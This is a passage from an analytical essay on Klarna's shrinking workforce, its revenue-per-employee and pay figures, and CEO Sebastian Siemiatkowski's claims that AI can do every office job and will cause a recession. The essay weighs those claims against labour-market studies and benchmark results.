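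Overhiring probably explains a good part of the rest. Many technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back, and Hogg lists this among the reasons their revenue per employee was rising. According to the TechCrunch article, Klarna's staff at the end of 2024 was only back to roughly its 2021 level. If Klarna grew from about 3,500 people to 7,000 and then shrank back, it had already run without the extra people and could probably do so again. Other companies were cutting staff without attributing it to AI. On the day The Next Web reported Klarna's freeze, Spotify announced it would lay off 17 percent of its staff to cut costs.

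Revenue can also grow without creating much work. Most of a payment company's transactions run through software, and a $1,000 loan takes little more staff time than a $100 one. Klarna's interest income rose 29 percent in 2025, partly because it made more of its longer loans. It also sold its checkout business in 2024, which left it with less to run.

AI did produce the chatbot's savings, but they came from lower bills for contractors, not from the hiring freeze. It would be more embarrassing if Klarna had moved employees' work to outsiders to make its headcount look better. Its annual report shows no sign of this among individual consultants, whose number fell from 419 to 354 in 2025, but it doesn't give the number of people working for Klarna at outside firms.

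I'd guess that AI mattered little to the fall in headcount in 2023, when Klarna was shedding people it could spare, and more in each year after that.

### Revenue per employee, and pay

Klarna's favourite measure of its efficiency is revenue per employee, which the company says reached $1.24 million in 2025, 3.6 times the 2022 figure. Halving the staff would have doubled the figure by itself, and revenue growth multiplied it by about another 1.8. The measure also excludes outsourced agents, so Klarna could raise it by outsourcing its legal work, even if the outside firm charged more than the in-house lawyers cost.

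Siemiatkowski seems to have kept his promise about pay. Klarna said in November 2025 that average pay had risen 60 percent, and in February he said it had risen nearly 50 percent, according to Munis. If both figures start from 2022, Klarna's payroll fell by 19 to 24 percent while its staff fell by 49 percent, so more than half of what Klarna saved when people left went to the people who stayed.

A typical employee didn't necessarily get a 50 percent raise. When a company stops hiring, it stops adding people on junior salaries, so average pay goes up even if nobody's pay changes. Klarna also reports that engineers, who tend to earn more, make up a growing share of its workforce. The average shows little about how evenly Klarna shared the money. In 2025 its highest-paid person received 467 times the median employee's total pay.

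The comparison with flat costs may leave out some of the extra pay. Payment Expert reported a 2 percent rise in operating expenses, but the original announcement by Klarna (2025) gave that figure for "adjusted" operating expenses. Klarna's adjusted operating profit excludes share-based pay, along with depreciation and restructuring costs, and its adjusted expenses presumably do too. Share-based pay at the Swedish holding company rose from 901 million kronor in 2024 to 1,499 million in 2025.

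Costs were no longer flat by 2026. In the second quarter Klarna spent $407 million on technology, marketing, customer service and administration, up 24 percent from a year earlier, while revenue grew 27 percent. Marketing and administration made up most of the increase, and technology costs rose only 8 percent, so the increase isn't evidence that Klarna's engineers had become less productive. But Klarna had already made the easiest cuts, and as its staff shrinks, their pay makes up a smaller share of costs each year.

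## The claim that AI can do every job, and the forecast of recession

Klarna's shrinking staff has several explanations. Siemiatkowski has nonetheless drawn broader conclusions from this one company, first claiming that AI can do every job and then forecasting a recession.

### What he said, and when

Siemiatkowski made the boldest version of this claim in a Bloomberg interview, apparently the December 2024 one in which he also discussed the hiring freeze. Burleigh (2025), in *Klarna’s CEO warns AI is already capable of doing any human job*, quotes him as saying "AI can already do all of the jobs that we, as humans, do". He added that it was "just a question about how we apply it and use it", a qualifier missing from the headline.

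The same month, Klarna had an AI double of Siemiatkowski present its third-quarter results on video. According to Entrepreneur, the double sounded robotic but finished in 82 seconds. Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that lawyers, chief executives and bankers are the least liked, and that he was two of the three, so "Let's replace our jobs first." In May 2025 a smoother double announced "profit, growth, and AI is the engine driving it all". Klarna had made a net loss of $99 million in the quarter being reported. Fore writes in *AI enabled Klarna to halve its workforce* that Klarna also opened an "AI CEO Hotline", which answers customers in Siemiatkowski's conversational style.

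The double was reading a script, which is a very small part of running a bank. Siemiatkowski doesn't expect it to replace him any time soon, according to *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski’s blunt truths about Klarna’s AI-first future* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2025).

His remark about all jobs caused a stir, and he explained it in a post on X. Siemiatkowski argued that work is "simply reasoning combined with knowledge/experience" and that the breakthrough in reasoning had already happened. He wrote that his work was a large part of who he was, and that he found it "gloomy" to think it might become unnecessary. *Klarna CEO says he feels ‘gloomy’ because AI is developing so quickly* (Lake, 2025) dates the post to Sunday, 5 January 2025, but the copy embedded in the article shows 6 January. Time zones probably explain the difference, since Sunday evening in New York is already Monday in Stockholm. Fortune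 ran the article again in December 2025, which can make the post look almost a year newer than it is.

Siemiatkowski said on the Times Tech Podcast in June 2025 that losses of office jobs usually lead to "at least a recession in the short term", and that he didn't see how to avoid one (Hogg, 2025, *Klarna CEO predicts AI-driven job displacement will cause a recession*). He also said that economic predictions are "like horoscopes", and he didn't say when the recession would come or how large it would be.

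In October 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg Television that his "tech bros" were "not to the point" about the coming shift in office work. He said new jobs would come, but too late for the translator in Brussels, who is "not going to become a YouTube influencer tomorrow". The interview appears in Advisor Perspectives' *AI Jobs Shock Is Coming and Firms Aren’t Ready, Klarna CEO Says* (2025). He had already told Edgecliffe-Johnson that some Silicon Valley chief executives reassure audiences in public but admit in private that "the jobs are gone". He called this dishonest.

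In February 2026 Siemiatkowski said he was "more in Dario's camp", according to Munis. He meant Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Amodei's timeframe was about five years, according to City AM's *Klarna boss*. Siemiatkowski agreed only that there would be "a very big shift", a vaguer prediction that is harder to test. He also shares Elon Musk's hope that, after a period of turmoil, AI will bring a "golden age" in which people need to work less.

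Siemiatkowski sounded calmer by the middle of 2026. In an interview for Semafor's *Klarna on the fight for ‘top of wallet’* (2026), he said that AI had been writing code as well as human engineers since November 2025, though people still had to check it. He also saw "a real place for humans" in banking, and he didn't repeat the forecast of recession.

Taken together, these remarks make an argument with four steps:

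1. AI can do the work that office workers do.
2. Companies will use it for that work.
3. The people they no longer need will not find other jobs quickly.
4. The lost pay will reduce spending enough to cause a recession.

### Can AI do the work?

Akash Nigam, who runs the AI avatar company Genies, told Lake that a chief executive needs emotional intelligence, adaptability and "nuanced leadership", qualities that AI could not yet fully replicate. Siemiatkowski has made similar exceptions. On the 2024 Sequoia Capital podcast, he said he was "much less impressed" with AI's advertising copy than with its images, because language models are trained towards the average and "creativity is not the average".

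He answers such objections with his qualifier from December 2024, that the ability exists and people only have to apply it. He made a similar point to Semafor about customer service, saying AI mostly fails there because nobody has given it the right context. That is often true, as Klarna found when it rewrote its manuals. But the qualifier also makes his claim almost impossible to refute, because he can blame any failure on bad application.

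Paid freelance work offers a fairer test. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, ten months after Siemiatkowski said AI could already do every job, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months. The failure of 2024's chatbots to finish a simple project is probably no longer a good reason to ridicule Siemiatkowski.

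Siemiatkowski was still wrong about 2024. Anthropic's comparison gives about 21 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model from the same company, so a better model roughly doubled the score. Newer models would have made little difference if the ability had already existed and companies only had to learn to use it. Even Fable 5.2 falls short on nearly three projects in five, and a client who doesn't know which ones still has to pay somebody to check them all. The index also covers only work that people can do remotely, and a job usually includes more than a series of separate projects.

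Outside forecasters expect a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. They answered in April and May 2026, before Anthropic published the 41.3 percent figure.

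Those dates don't rule out the rest of Siemiatkowski's argument. AI could take over much ordinary office work long before it beats the best tenth of professionals in every field. A recession could happen without AI doing every job, or even most of them.

### Will companies use it?

A company may not use AI for a job even if AI can do it. In October 2025, Klarna was still using little AI in deciding whom to lend to, according to Advisor Perspectives, although this is the central decision in a lender's business and Klarna's chief executive had wanted the company to be OpenAI's guinea pig.

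Siemiatkowski's evidence that other companies will follow comes mostly from emails he receives. He told the Times podcast that a chief executive emails him almost every day wanting to "compare notes" on efficiency, and that the jobs in those emails add up to a considerable number, City AM reported. But executives who want to cut staff are more likely to write to him than those who tried AI and found it disappointing, who have little reason to get in touch.

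Siemiatkowski also looks up other companies' headcounts on LinkedIn, as a "bullsh*t detector" for how serious their leaders are about automation, according to Edgecliffe-Johnson. But this method can't distinguish automation from other reasons a company might shrink. Siemiatkowski says his own overhiring partly caused the losses that led Klarna to cut staff, so someone applying his method to Klarna would have attributed cuts that corrected his overhiring to AI.

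Colliander (2026), in *Här slår AI mot jobben* ("Here AI hits the jobs"), cites figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing that AI was the most common reason US employers gave for job cuts in the first eight months of 2026. Yet total planned cuts were the lowest in four years, and hiring plans were the highest since 2023. Employers may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or AI may be replacing some workers while the rest of the economy hires more.

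However, layoff counts would miss companies that, like Klarna, shrink by not replacing workers who leave. If other companies are copying Klarna, hiring should fall, especially of young people looking for a first job. The rise in US hiring plans is therefore better evidence against Siemiatkowski than the fall in layoffs.

### Will displaced workers find other jobs?

Siemiatkowski accepts the usual objection that technology has always created new jobs to replace the old ones, but he thinks it leaves out the people who lose their jobs in the meantime. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, he recalled hearing that Brussels employs about 10,000 people to translate European laws, and he said AI had made them "almost redundant". A 55-year-old translator can't easily start a new career.

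When Klarna eliminates roles, it puts the affected employees "on the bench" until a colleague resigns and a post opens. Siemiatkowski told Edgecliffe-Johnson that 80 percent find a new position within days. This works because about a fifth of Klarna's staff leave each year. Most of them presumably go to other employers, so the arrangement would stop working if every employer adopted Klarna's hiring freeze at once.

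Sweden's labour market looks a little like what Siemiatkowski fears. *Sweden's White-Collar Workers Now Bear the Brunt of Unemployment* (Farrahi and Enfeldt, 2026) cites figures from LO, the Swedish Trade Union Confederation, showing that since November 2022 registered unemployment has risen 45 percent in white-collar occupations and fallen 6 percent in blue-collar ones. White-collar vacancies have dropped by almost half. In earlier downturns, blue-collar workers suffered most. Within white-collar work, unemployment rose 47 percent in the quarter of occupations most exposed to generative AI (those with the most tasks it might do) and 10 percent in moderately exposed ones.

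Farrahi and Enfeldt warn against reading this as proof. Sweden had an economic downturn and rising interest rates over the same period, and employers don't necessarily use AI in the occupations most exposed to it. Technology companies that had hired too many people in the pandemic would also have cut office jobs, as Klarna did in 2022. Still, the difference between more and less exposed office work is what we would expect if Siemiatkowski were right.

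Two studies from 2025 used stronger methods and seem to disagree. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen examined records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service and software development, relative to less exposed occupations. They compared workers within the same firms, so company-wide downturns can't explain the gap. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly.

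In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support. They found that chatbots had made no measurable difference to either pay or hours.

Both results can be right, because employers can stop hiring beginners without lowering the pay of people already in the job. Klarna followed that pattern, losing young employees fastest while average pay rose. But both studies used data from before AI agents improved greatly in 2026, so neither can establish what is happening now.

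Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he did not see a "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. His view is especially awkward for Siemiatkowski because he works for Amodei. An effect on young workers in a few occupations could be real and still be too small to matter in a labour market as large as the U.S. one or to cause a recession.

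### From lost jobs to a recession

The weakest part of Siemiatkowski's argument is the link from job losses to recession. He said that a loss of office jobs "usually leads" to a recession, but in most downturns spending falls first, and companies then lay people off because they have fewer customers. A company that replaces staff with AI still has its customers, and it saves money.

One objection to the forecast is that the money companies save on wages can still be spent. Klarna gave more than half of what it saved on departing employees to the ones who stayed. Other companies might use their savings to cut prices, invest or pay shareholders more. A recession could still follow if the people who gained spent much less than the people who lost their pay, or if frightened office workers everywhere started saving. Siemiatkowski doesn't address this objection in his published remarks.

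The risk of recession also depends on how fast companies cut jobs. If they shrink as slowly as Klarna did, through people leaving by choice, the economy has years to adjust. Sudden mass layoffs would be much more dangerous, but Siemiatkowski doesn't expect any at Klarna, so the company is a poor model for the recession he predicts.

A white-collar recession would be bad for Klarna as a lender, which makes the forecast hard to dismiss as advertising for its technology. Hogg reports that Siemiatkowski told the Times podcast that for credit losses to really increase, "people have to lose jobs". Siemiatkowski argues that Klarna is protected because its loans are small and short-term. He told Semafor that if the economy worsens, Klarna can tighten its lending rules at once, and within about 60 days more than half of its loans will have been made under the new rules.

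That defence is reasonable for a $100 loan due next month, but weaker for the longer, interest-bearing loans that Klarna has been expanding, since a borrower with two years of payments ahead has more time to lose a job. A lender that thought a white-collar recession was close would normally make fewer of these longer loans. Siemiatkowski may trust Klarna to pick safe borrowers, or he may take his own forecast less seriously than the press did.

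### What he asks for, and which jobs he expects to last

Siemiatkowski doesn't want governments to stop AI. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, he said that less democratic countries might continue with it anyway. He would rather society support the people who lose their work, since not all of them can retrain. He hasn't said how much support they should get, how long it should last or who should pay for it.

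He is more specific about what companies should do. He told Edgecliffe-Johnson that they should tell employees how much change is coming, because hiding it to protect them destroys trust. Klarna shares the savings through pay, but that doesn't help people who leave or the applicants it never hires.

Siemiatkowski says AI can do every job, but he considers several kinds of work safer than others. He expects physical work such as driving a truck to last longer than desk work, because good robots are further off. He also told Edgecliffe-Johnson that a nurse would be harder to replace than a chief executive. At Klarna, he expects to keep people who look after large merchants, as well as more highly skilled customer-service agents for fraud and other complicated cases.

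He told Semafor that a customer who thinks a decision is unfair may refuse to take no for an answer from a machine, even if the machine is right. That exception fits his claim, because AI can do the task but the customer wants a human anyway. Trucks and nursing fit it less well, because he says the machines aren't ready. So by "all of the jobs" he can only have meant desk jobs, and his argument about reasoning and knowledge never applied to much else.

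The other AI risk he has discussed at any length is fraud. When asked on the Sequoia Capital podcast what policy he would choose if he could enact any, he put electronic identification ahead of help for displaced workers. He wanted something like a digital passport, preferably valid worldwide, so that people on a video call could check that they were talking to a real person. He doesn't appear to have said much in public about the dangers that most worry AI safety researchers, such as systems that escape human control.

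Siemiatkowski said Klarna had already made videos impersonating him that looked and sounded identical to him, and was about to send them to more than 1,000 of its largest merchants.
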